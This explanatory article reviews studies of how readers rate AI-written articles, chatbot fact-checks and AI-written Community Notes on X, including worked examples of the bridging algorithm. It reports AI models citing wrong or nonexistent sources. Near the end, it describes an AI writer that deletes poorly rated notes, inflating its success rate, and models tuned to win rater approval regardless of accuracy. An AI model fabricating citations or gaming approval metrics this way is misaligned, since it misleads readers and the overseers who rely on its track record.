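Readers said that the models' articles were well organised, came to the point quickly and kept a neutral tone. They described some of the human articles as scattered, "angry" or "accusatory". They also liked the models' references to reputable sources, although some of these citations were wrong or did not exist. The study did not ask readers to check the facts, and its minimum reading time was five minutes for ten articles, a pace of nearly 700 words a minute.

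The preference surprised Zhou and colleagues because software had scored the models' articles lower on persuasive strategies, certainty, and appeals to authority and fairness. A readability formula also rated them harder to read. They concluded that readers may value a professional appearance over careful reasoning.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. For most of these measures, the software gave each article the score of its highest-scoring paragraph. The human articles in this analysis were more than twice as long, so they had more chances to reach a high score. If paragraph scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest of 14 would average 0.93 and the highest of 6 would average 0.86. The readers compared articles of equal length, but their human articles came from the short end of the range and may not represent professional work in general.

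### What can move a preference

The order in which readers see two articles can affect which one they choose. Suppose readers who compare the articles carefully choose article A 65% of the time, but in one comparison out of five the reader picks whichever came first. A will win 72% of the comparisons if it always comes first and 52% if it always comes second. Shuffling the order gives an average of 62%, which is fair to both articles but slightly understates the preference for A among careful readers.

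Order also matters within a text. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where users choose between two anonymous chatbot answers, and warns that the opening words can influence these choices too much. *Power of the Crowd*, which covers experiments on corrections by social media users in Germany, Italy and the UK, reports that readers gave extra weight to what they had seen most recently.

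**Length and layout.** In a comparison of clinical answers, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers were generally longer, and a higher Bradley-Terry strength went with worse safety scores. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so it is hard to tell which of these features voters liked. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) separates them statistically, using about 137,000 votes from the French site. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning, but the votes can't show whether bold text sways people or better answers use more of it. Zhou and colleagues matched their articles for length but not for layout, and clear organisation was one of the main things their readers praised.

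**Source labels.** In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters who saw no labels slightly preferred AI-written text. When the researchers added labels, raters strongly preferred whichever text was marked "Human Generated", even when the labels were swapped. In *Know Your Author* (2026), however, labels made no reliable difference to ratings of short stories.

Readers can still guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text when the labels are removed. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that annotators preferred human text when they could recognise it and otherwise tended to prefer machine text. The 62% in the health study therefore applies to readers who had not been told about AI, and a newsroom that discloses its use of AI might get a different result.

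**Demand effects.** Participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who knows that a study compares AI with experts might side with the experts out of loyalty, or with the AI to seem open-minded. Zhou and colleagues gave their participants a neutral description, which reduces this risk. The risk may also be smaller than many critics assume, since even people paid to answer as researchers hoped have not consistently done so.

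### Equal trust for different reasons

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, studied trust, and made the source label part of the experiment. Their 291 American participants saw six headlines in simulated social media posts, with fact-checks attributed to either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Participants also saw one of three types of explanation, described in Penn State's account of the study, McVerry (2026), in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*:

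- **Evidence-based:** the fact-checker pointed to information that contradicted the post.
- **Feature-based:** it pointed to suspicious wording or unusual phrasing.
- **Black box:** it gave no reason.

Each participant saw only one combination of label and explanation, so nobody compared an AI fact-checker with a human one directly.

Participants trusted AI and humans about equally. Liao and colleagues attribute this to two stereotypes that roughly cancelled out. People think of AI as more objective and precise than humans, which raises trust, and as lacking human judgment, which lowers it. Participants tended to trust AI more to scan posts for warning signs and humans more to piece together evidence.

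The type of explanation changed which stereotype mattered. Participants understood the evidence-based explanation better than the feature-based one, but it also made them more likely to think that a machine lacks human judgment. A clearer explanation could therefore reduce trust in an AI fact-checker. Participants also preferred having an explanation to having none.

Equal trust here means the study found no clear difference. With about 145 people for each source label, it would probably have missed a gap smaller than a third of a standard deviation. In a larger experiment with 526 participants, *Can professional or AI fact checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) similarly found that attributing a fact-check to AI made it no more effective than attributing it to humans. Explaining how the fact-checking worked narrowed the gap between political groups in how credible they found the fact-checker.

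Trust also affects how closely people look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, the 208 participants rated the evidence documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI's advice was correct. The more participants trusted the AI, the more they relied on its explanations and the less they relied on the documents. High trust was not always an advantage, because the AI was sometimes wrong.

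In a pilot for that study, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers instead asked participants whether they would use the AI's verdict or do more research. The new question measures reliance on the system, while the old one was closer to measuring discernment.

### Accurate on false headlines, but no help to readers

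In the best-known experiment on discernment, run in 2023 when ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks written by people.

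ChatGPT gave these verdicts:

| | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT caught 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not improve participants' discernment. Among participants who always saw them, discernment fell by 4.5 points (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9). Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points.

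Human fact-checks helped mostly by persuading people to believe true headlines, which accounted for 15.6 of the 18.1 points of benefit. They barely changed belief in false headlines. ChatGPT was good at identifying false headlines, but even correct fact-checks of those made little difference, and it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones.

ChatGPT's mistakes also did harm. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Averaged over the 20 headlines of each kind, the first change lowered discernment by 2.6 points and the second by 0.9, so these six headlines account for 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost.

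When ChatGPT was unsure, it often said that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. Readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. Unsure answers also made people 9.8 points more willing to share the false headlines. However, only two false headlines received such answers, so the effect may be specific to those two.

Participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks did no better. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, those who looked at the fact-check were about 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. People may have chosen to check headlines they already believed, so this doesn't show that looking caused the belief.

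The experiment does not fairly compare AI with human fact-checkers, because the human fact-checks opened with a clear and correct verdict on every headline, whereas ChatGPT was right on 21 of 40. The researchers also collected the data on human fact-checks a year later, after reviewers asked for it, so they did not assign participants at random between this condition and the others. The results do show that fact-checks which are right only half the time don't help readers, even if they catch nearly all the falsehoods.

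### Newer chatbots

More accurate chatbots have since produced better results. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discuss each one with a chatbot and rate their trust again. The chatbots used GPT-5.1 with web search, and the researchers gave them left-leaning or right-leaning sources and instructions. Participants used both chatbots in the first study and chose one in the second. The table shows the average change in trust.

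| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbots were right on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the study, the chatbot and the type of headline, so they usually moved people in the right direction. But a wrong verdict on a true headline did as much harm as a correct one did good. Excluding "unverifiable" answers, a chatbot therefore helps with true headlines only if it gets more than about half of them right. In 2023, ChatGPT called three true headlines true and four others false.

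An "unverifiable" verdict from newer chatbots lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers in 2023 had raised belief in them. The newer chatbots had to open with a one-word verdict, which may sound more like a warning than a paragraph saying that a headline could be true.

These chatbots had an advantage because they could often look up the answer, as GPT-4o Search could with PolitiFact's articles. The researchers took the false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible. The design may also exaggerate the changes in ratings, because participants rated the same headline just before and just after hearing from a chatbot, which may suggest to them that the researchers expect a change. In the 2023 experiment, each participant rated a headline only once.

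He and colleagues found that political differences between the participant and the chatbot mattered little, but naming the chatbot can matter more. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) tested fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity on 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When the researchers named the model that wrote the fact-check, responses to Grok split along party lines, but responses to Perplexity did not.

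All these experiments measured discernment while readers could see the fact-check. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, also tested people without it. Over a month, 67 participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help. Unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because participants missed more of the fakes.

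Before the study, the researchers removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so the 21 points are close to a best case. The fall is harder to interpret because nobody in the study worked without AI for the month, so tiredness or harder items could explain part of it. When participants judged items at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, their accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, and this was not statistically significant.

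## AI-written Community Notes rated by users of X

Unlike the participants in those experiments, volunteers on X rate fact-checks without researchers asking them to, and their ratings determine which ones the public sees. X started this programme, Community Notes, in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes on posts that they think are misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

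A note that wins enough support gets the status "currently rated helpful" and appears under the post for everyone. If contributors reject it, it becomes "currently rated not helpful". Most notes remain at "needs more ratings". In September 2025 X began accepting notes from AI writers, which are programs that developers register with the platform. Human contributors rate these notes like any others. X publishes the notes and the ratings, so researchers can compare AI and human notes.

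### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

Under a simple majority vote, whichever political camp had more raters would decide. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which favors notes that people who usually disagree with each other both find helpful. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the core formula, which predicts the rating that rater u will give to note n:

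predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is the rater's generosity, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale. The algorithm learns this scale from patterns of agreement among raters in past ratings. In practice, the scale closely follows politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above. The note's helpfulness score, iₙ, is the approval that neither generosity nor politics explains. To appear publicly, a note must score at least 0.40, have a position between −0.5 and 0.5, and meet several other conditions.

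In the following invented example, μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for every rater, and all the raters sit at either −0.8 or 0.8:

| | "Helpful" from left-leaning raters | "Helpful" from right-leaning raters | "Helpful" overall | Note's position | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 15 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

Note A has more helpful votes, but the raters' political leanings explain most of them. For note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1 for a right-leaning rater and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0 for a left-leaning one, which are the ratings they gave. Only note B passes the threshold.

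### Why notes with few ratings score lower

The algorithm also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, so that a few lucky ratings or a handful of coordinated supporters can't push a note through. Laprevotte works out the size of the effect:

iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the average approval that remains after allowing for generosity and politics. In effect, every note starts with nine extra ratings that show no approval at all. A note with an r̄ of 0.5 would get these scores:

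| Number of ratings | 5 | 10 | 22 | 36 | 51 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Raters like the note equally well in every column, but it passes the threshold only at 36 ratings. A "helpful" rating from someone who rates nearly everything helpful can lower a note's score, because it adds less approval than the note's current average.

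Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were waiting for more ratings and met every condition of the core algorithm except the score. About a third would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they had, but many never will. Among the older notes in this third, 44% got no more ratings from established contributors after the first day.

Laprevotte also tested a different rule, which publishes a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. On past data, the rule would have added 35,945 notes, and a sample of raters graded them about as highly as the notes that only X's algorithm had published. A note without helpful status may therefore be as good as one with it.

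### A field study of 1,614 AI notes

This matters when comparing AI and human notes, because they collect ratings at different rates. Li and Bakker ran an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5 mini then decided whether the post needed a note and wrote one of under 280 characters. Both models are now well behind the best available. The AI writer wrote no note for 29.0% of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and for another 6.9% because it lacked evidence.

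The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors had written 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 raters.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached helpful status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Reached not-helpful status | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
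| Median time to helpful status | 7.4 hours | 5.9 hours |

Human notes reached helpful status more often, but human writers could also start earlier. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes stay visible for longer and in a more prominent place, so they collect more ratings. With the medians in the table, if raters liked an AI note and a human note equally well (an r̄ of 0.5), the AI note would score 0.36 and the human note 0.43, so X would show only the human note.

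### Correcting for the head start

Li and Bakker's main correction sets aside the status of notes and predicts single ratings. They fitted a mixed model, a regression that gives every note and every rater a separate starting level, so that one generous rater or one popular note can't drive the result. It estimates the AI notes' advantage on the 0 to 1 rating scale, for a rater at position f, as

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

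| Rater's position | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advantage | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.17 |

A rater at the political centre gives human notes about 0.79 on average and AI notes about 0.89. The advantage shrinks towards both extremes, faster on the right, and falls to zero at about 0.55.

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum, and the simple averages are consistent with this. On the average AI note, 73.1% of right-leaning raters chose "helpful", compared with 67.5% on the average human note. But these averages give a note with two ratings from right-leaning users the same weight as one with two hundred. When Li and Bakker put raters into three groups instead of fitting a curve, the estimated lead for AI notes was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only 0.012 among right-leaning ones. The evidence that right-leaning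 raters rate AI notes higher is therefore weak.

The estimate for the centre is more robust. It is 0.096 when the analysis includes only posts with both kinds of note, and 0.105 after adjusting for the time between a note's publication and each rating. It fell to 0.066 when Li and Bakker gave each post, rather than each note, its own baseline. AI notes were longer and had more links, but adjusting for such features lowered the estimate only to 0.088.

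The subject made a larger difference. The advantage was 0.170 on health and 0.145 on conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It was 0.031 on posts about AI-generated content, too small to distinguish from zero. Full Fact's chatbots also did badly on AI-generated pictures.

The next correction keeps only ratings from people who rated every note on a post, so that the AI and human notes have the same raters. Li and Bakker reran X's scoring algorithm on these 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. After allowing for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which was statistically significant but small. With only about eight ratings per note, few notes could pass the threshold (2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes), so this comparison gives little evidence about which notes X would have shown.

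Li and Bakker also compared ratings by the same person in 21,978 cases where someone had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The AI note got the higher rating in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%, and the rest were ties. The AI notes' 54.4% win rate from the Bradley-Terry model leaves out the ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 51.3%.

This advantage is much smaller than the mixed model's estimate. If the winning margins were the same on both sides, AI notes would lead by at most 0.026 on the rating scale, a quarter of the mixed model's 0.104. One reason for the gap may be that the larger figure describes raters at the centre and draws on many people who rated only one of the notes. Another possible reason is that people who read two notes on a post learn from one before rating the other. X doesn't record the reading order.

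### Equal weights for posts

A post with many human notes can also distort the result. Li and Bakker compared X's own scores for the notes in 1,020 pairs, each with one AI note and one human note on the same post. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs. When every post had equal weight, however many pairs it contributed, the figure fell to 46.4% (95% confidence interval 42.8% to 50.1%).

For example, suppose an AI writer beats eight of the ten human notes on one post and loses to the only human note on each of two others. It wins 8 of 12 pairs, or 67%, but its average win rate per post is (80% + 0% + 0%) / 3, or 27%. An AI writer can therefore raise its unweighted figure by beating many weak notes on one popular post. X's scores still penalize notes with few ratings, though, so the weighted figure probably understates how much raters liked the AI notes.

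Two other checks bring the exposure of the notes closer together:

| | AI notes with helpful status | Human notes with helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other on the same post | 21.6% | 22.8% |

In both checks, the human notes' lead nearly or completely disappears and AI notes don't take a clear lead either, so the AI writer was about as good as human contributors at winning broad approval. The hour-long window includes only 190 AI notes and 215 human ones. The clearest difference is in rejections. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 0.6% of AI notes and 4.6% of human notes ended up rated not helpful.

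### Tags as error codes

Contributors can also tick tags to explain a rating, and 88.1% of the ratings had at least one tag. The tags for "not helpful" and "somewhat helpful" ratings classify a note's faults. The table shows how often raters who criticised a note chose each of these tags, averaged over posts with both kinds of note.

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes | Nearest error code |
|---|---|---|---|
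| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% | Missing context |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% | None |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% | Wrong verdict |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% | Unsupported statement |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% | Unsupported statement |
| Irrelevant sources | 15.9% | 15.9% | Irrelevant context |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% | None |

Raters complained less often about bias, speculation and poor sources in AI notes. The difference for "incorrect" was not statistically significant. Raters chose "note not needed" more often for AI notes, which is a complaint about the choice of claim, the first step of a fact-check, rather than the text. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer often took jokes, satire and personal opinions literally and corrected them, even though their prompts told it to check whether other users were treating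 the post as a joke.

Other AI writers also write notes that raters consider unnecessary. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all the AI writers that were active between September 2025 and March 2026. Raters who called an AI note unhelpful chose "note not needed" 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was only making a joke about it. Another correctly stated that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

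These percentages are shares of critical ratings, which AI notes get less often than human notes. In the field study, the average shares of "not helpful" ratings were close to 16% for AI notes and 25% for human notes. If those were the shares of critical ratings, "incorrect" would appear on 3.8% of all ratings of AI notes and 5.7% of all ratings of human notes. Even "note not needed" would be slightly less common for AI notes, at 5.9% compared with 6.4%. The tags are therefore better evidence of what raters dislike about bad AI notes than of how many AI notes are bad.

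"Incorrect" also covers more than factual error, since someone who dislikes a note's conclusion can tick it without opening the source.

### What helpful ratings leave open

X's rating form identifies AI-written notes with a label in purple text. If the label makes raters like the notes less, as happened in one of the experiments with source labels, the field study understates how much they would like the AI notes without it. Li and Bakker couldn't remove the label, so they couldn't measure its effect.

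Li and Bakker tested an AI writer they had built and had refined for a month by studying its mistakes. They published its code and prompts so others can repeat the test. Their result doesn't carry over to every AI writer, though. R Street Institute found 24 active AI accounts, and their success varied widely. Among notes that had been rated either helpful or not helpful, the seven busiest accounts had more than 86% rated helpful, while the two weakest had 32% and 46%. Li and Bakker cite a 2026 study by Gong and Wu for a description of the AI writers as a group.

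The raters may not be typical of X's users, because people who volunteer to judge corrections probably care more about them than most users do. Those who rated every note on a post did resemble the other raters in political position and in how generously they rated.

Ratings also can't show when a writer should have written a note but didn't. Li and Bakker tracked the posts their AI writer skipped. Of those it classified as needing no note, 38.6% later received a human note, and 7.8% received one that reached helpful status. Of those it skipped for lack of evidence, 12.2% later received a helpful human note. It skipped many sports posts for this reason, for instance, and people later wrote notes on 94% of them.

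The most important limit is that a note rated helpful isn't necessarily accurate. The bridging algorithm guards against errors that only one political side would accept, but a note that repeats a mistaken belief shared by both sides can still pass.

Contributors' approval has coincided with accuracy for notes on COVID-19 vaccines. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a 2024 study in which 97% of these notes were entirely accurate, though they were written before X admitted AI writers. The fact-checkers who took part in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) valued community notes for covering more claims than professionals can, but also saw uneven quality, a risk of bias and slow publication.

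Raters stop some errors, but voting doesn't prevent all the harm. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI notes that called Donald Trump a private citizen or said that his presidency had ended in 2021. Contributors voted these down. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly dated MSNBC's new video of a Boston protest to 2017. The note never reached helpful status, so by X's own measure the system worked. But contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread far enough for Senator Ted Cruz to post the false claim.

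### Why counts of all notes favor AI

In raw totals for the whole platform, AI notes reached helpful status more often than human notes, the reverse of Li and Bakker's raw totals. R Street Institute counted 31,464 AI notes, of which 18.0% reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In Li and Bakker's field study, the rates were 13.1% for AI notes and 18.0% for human notes. The AI rates are fairly close, but R Street's human rate is about half the field study's because the two analyses include different human notes.

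Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts where their AI writer had also written one. Many users had already flagged those posts as misleading, so contributors had a reason to look at them and rate the notes. R Street Institute counted every human note, including those on posts that hardly anyone saw. AI writers can't write on most such posts, because X gives them lists of posts that users have asked about. R Street Institute's comparison therefore partly reflects that AI writers get posts whose notes are more likely to be rated.

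Among notes that reached a final status, R Street Institute also found that 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were helpful. The same calculation on Li and Bakker's figures gives 92% and 81%. This measure excludes notes that had too few ratings, but it also excludes most notes. About 72% of the AI notes and 80% of the human notes in R Street Institute's data had not reached a final status, and some of these had plenty of support, but only from one political side.

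### People correcting an AI's draft

Since February 2026, X has also offered collaborative notes. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. Grok can then publish a revised version. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions that appeared on 10,600 posts up to early May.

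Only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI writers and 9.0% of human notes. The AI-writer and human figures cover notes from the whole platform since the feature began, not notes on the same posts, so they resemble R Street Institute's totals more than Li and Bakker's. About three-quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note, so people and AI writers may have skipped these posts because they were hard to check or drew little attention.

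X counts every revision as a new note, so several drafts of one note may count as failures before the last succeeds. This may also explain part of the low rate. Even if each success belonged to a different post, though, the rate per post would be only about 3%.

A shortage of raters explains more. Collaborative notes had a median of 5 raters over all their versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Miller and colleagues say that a note effectively needs 10 ratings to reach helpful status, so at least half of the collaborative notes had almost no chance of reaching it, however good they were.

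To study the suggestions themselves, De and colleagues used a code list in the proper sense. Two researchers developed the codes on 100 suggestions and tested them on another 100, where their kappa was 0.88 for the purpose of a suggestion. GPT-5.5 then coded the rest. Its kappa with the two researchers was 0.78 and 0.85. The main types were:

| Type of suggestion | Share of suggestions | Share that Grok used |
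|---|---|---|
| Disputes the claim | 40.1% | – |
| Says whether the post needs a note | 21.4% | – |
| Adds context | 15.7% | – |
| Criticises a source | 7.3% | 37.7% |
| Expresses a personal value | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Objects to AI notes | 4.8% | 4% |
| Edits the wording | 4.1% | 31.3% |

The second row again shows that many contributors question the need for a note more than its contents. The label on AI notes also seems to affect some raters, since 4.8% objected to AI itself.

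The last version of a collaborative note scored significantly higher than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. De and colleagues attribute this to the human feedback. However, only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so some of the change may come from a different group of raters. Low scores also tend to rise when measured again, even if nothing has improved, because some were low by chance. Notes that started lower did gain more in the study.

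### From a tenth of visible notes to half

The share of visible notes written by AI grew quickly, according to CJR, the news site Indicator and X's own team:

| Period | AI's share of notes with helpful status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 5% to 10%, from eight accounts | CJR |
| December 2025 | 11% | Indicator |
| January 2026 | About 18% | Indicator |
| May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight accounts | Indicator |
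| June 2026 | 52%, from X's own writer | Miller and colleagues |

Indicator described the bots behind the May figure as anonymous. Some of them presumably belonged to X, whose Community Writer runs under several accounts. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X, measured Community Writer's share of notes and ratings in June 2026. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those with helpful status, and received 22% of the ratings. AI hasn't simply replaced human writers, since 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human note at all and 30% had no AI note.

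X limits how many notes an AI writer may propose. A new writer must first submit 50 notes that pass automatic checks for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes. A 10% hit rate allows 50 notes a day, and a 20% hit rate allows 500. AI writers with a good record also see posts sooner and get longer lists of them, including posts with only one sign of user doubt.

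Where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts, excluding notes it later deleted. This reverses the timing problem that Li and Bakker had to correct for, so a raw comparison made today could favor AI notes for the same reason that the earlier one favored human notes.

The Community Writer also deletes notes that are rated poorly. It checks the ratings every minute and can remove a note after only three ratings. Suppose a writer proposes 100 notes, of which 10 would be rated helpful and 4 unhelpful. Among notes with a final status, its success rate is 10 out of 14, or 71%. If it deletes three of the unhelpful notes before they get a final status, the rate rises to 10 out of 11, or 91%, even though it wrote the same notes. Miller and colleagues allow for this by counting deleted notes together with unhelpful ones.

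The ratings also shape what the AI writes. X trained a version of Grok on what contributors had found helpful, and another model rejects drafts that contributors would probably not approve. The template system in the 2026 article-writing competition was fitted to its grader in a similar way. The contributors on X are better judges than that small grading model because they are part of the audience. But a model that learns from their ratings can get better at winning approval without becoming more accurate, so the share of notes rated helpful could rise whether or not accuracy improved. To tell the difference, someone would have to check a sample of the notes against their sources without seeing how contributors had rated them.
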